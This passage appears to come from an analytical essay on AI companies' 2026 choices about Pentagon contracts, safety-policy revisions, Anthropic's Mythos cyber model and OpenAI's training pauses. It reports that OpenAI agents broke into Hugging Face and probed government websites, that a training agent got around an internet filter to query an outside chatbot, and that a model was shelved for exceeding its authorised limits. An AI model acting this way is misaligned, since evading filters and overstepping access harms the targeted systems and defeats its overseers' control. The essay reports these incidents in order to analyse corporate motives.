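| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" and lost its place | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | Accepted "all lawful purposes", in the cloud only | Three forbidden uses, which OpenAI says its own software and staff help to enforce |
| Google | Classified agreement announced on 1 May | The department gave almost no details |
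| xAI | Classified agreement announced on 1 May, through SpaceX | The department gave almost no details |

Hegseth's January order suggests that Google and xAI also accepted "any lawful use". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Defense Department had published no meaningful information about safeguards against misuse.

The companies that signed clearly took on more risk, because their models now run on classified networks, where outsiders can't easily see mistakes. Refusing would have put their political support at risk, since Hegseth had just acted against a company that refused. They also had a commercial reason to sign, because a competitor had just lost its place. OpenAI gives a third reason, that it wants the people defending the country to have the best tools. It also asked the department to offer every AI company the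 same terms, which a firm seeking special favour would have little reason to do. But OpenAI gave up nothing by asking, so the request is only weak evidence of good faith.

The number of suppliers also affects what a refusal can achieve. Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch, but when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it lost a customer and the military got much of what it wanted from other companies. A company that wants to prevent harm may reasonably conclude that it should stay and argue for safeguards, but a company that only wants the contract can use the same argument.

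### A weaker promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the dangers of more capable models. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

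Competitors' progress was among the reasons Anthropic gave for the change. If it stopped work for six months while a less careful rival continued, the rival would reach the same capabilities first, Anthropic would lose money and influence, and the public might be no safer. The objection is that if every company reasons this way, none will ever pause. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

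Apart from the shared date, there is little evidence that Anthropic changed the policy to appease Hegseth. A complete rewrite of a safety policy takes longer than a day, although the dispute with the Pentagon had been going on since the autumn. The Pentagon's demand was about how the military could use Claude, not when Anthropic should stop training new models. Two days after the change, Anthropic refused the demand.

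Competition explains Anthropic's policy change better than political pressure does. The new policy lets the company follow its competitors in taking more risk, as Fannie Mae eventually did, though Anthropic wrote the exception down in advance. The change did not immediately increase the company's exposure, but the policy no longer rules out a dangerous choice the company might later want to make.

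### Free help with cyber defence

Anthropic's next move fits the political-support hypothesis better than anything else it did that year. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a new model, Mythos, to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use Mythos. It then gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to protecting critical software at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April Amodei had discussions with senior White House officials that Anthropic called productive.

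The National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos around that time, according to news reports that Lin cited. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling together. Anthropic had lost official favour over a different dangerous activity, and Mythos was helping it regain some.

Anthropic voluntarily gave up revenue on work that officials could see, as the hypothesis predicts. But companies often launch products by giving important customers free access, and a company worried about cyberattacks would want defenders to have the model first. On 5 March, Amodei had also said that Anthropic would keep supplying its models to the Pentagon at nominal cost until the military had replaced them.

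It is also unclear whether the danger increased. Each new user of a model that can find software flaws increases the chance that the model leaks, but defenders who find a flaw first can repair it before an attacker uses it. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once, it would have earned more and pleased officials less, and the danger would probably have been greater. The wish for political favour may have encouraged Anthropic to make the safer choice.

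### OpenAI stops training

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

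A few days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

President Trump opposed a slowdown. At the end of September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. If OpenAI had been acting only to please him, it would have kept training, or at least paused without announcing it.

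But the support of officials other than the president also mattered. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies. The Associated Press also reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. A company facing this scrutiny has an obvious political reason to be seen to stop. In the earlier model's terms, each additional unit of exposure had begun to lose more support than it won. Caution may not have lost OpenAI any support from Trump, who signed the Accord with OpenAI and five other companies on 29 September, four days after news of the second pause.

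OpenAI had good reasons to pause that did not involve politics. It could not safely sell agents that ignored their limits, and it risked lawsuits and losing control of its own computers. Its first pause came after the attack had become public but before Hawley's investigation. Keeley's account of banks also fits, because OpenAI could lose an extremely valuable business through one spectacular failure.

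OpenAI's caution also had limits. It paused its largest training run over the summer, but on 3 September, six days after restarting it, the company began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework. It restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also kept its models on the Pentagon's classified networks that summer.

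The theory predicts roughly that mixture if public blame matters most. Investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI within days, and the company slowed down. But OpenAI accepted work on classified networks, where the public may not learn for years that a model contributed to a wrong target or to unlawful surveillance. Anthropic does not fit the pattern, since it refused the uses where its mistakes would have been hardest to see.

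### Why the motives remain uncertain

Economists who studied Indian banks could compare states that voted in different years. The leading American AI companies all faced the same president and defence secretary in the same months, and there is no similar group of companies that officials left alone. Anthropic and OpenAI received nearly the same demand and gave opposite answers, but Anthropic had built its reputation on caution, so its answer might have differed from OpenAI's even without any threat.

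The lawsuits have at least produced documents written before anyone knew how the dispute would end, including emails between Amodei and Michael from December 2025 to March 2026. The reasons Amodei gave in private match the ones he gave in public, which makes it less likely that he invented the safety concerns for the press. But he was writing to the other side in a negotiation, so the emails were bargaining tools as well as a record of what he thought.

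Amodei's leaked memo to his staff is more candid, and it does mention political favour. He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its limits. If the company's refusal was only one of several reasons it lost support, as he thought, accepting the Pentagon's terms might not have saved it, and refusing would have done it less harm than it seemed. But he wrote the memo within hours of Trump's announcement, and chief executives also want to impress their employees.

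The lawsuits have not produced comparable emails or memos from OpenAI, Google or xAI. In September Biddle reported that The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the classified-network contracts of the companies other than OpenAI. Those contracts could show whether Google and xAI accepted the request for "minimal refusal rates" that OpenAI says it rejected.
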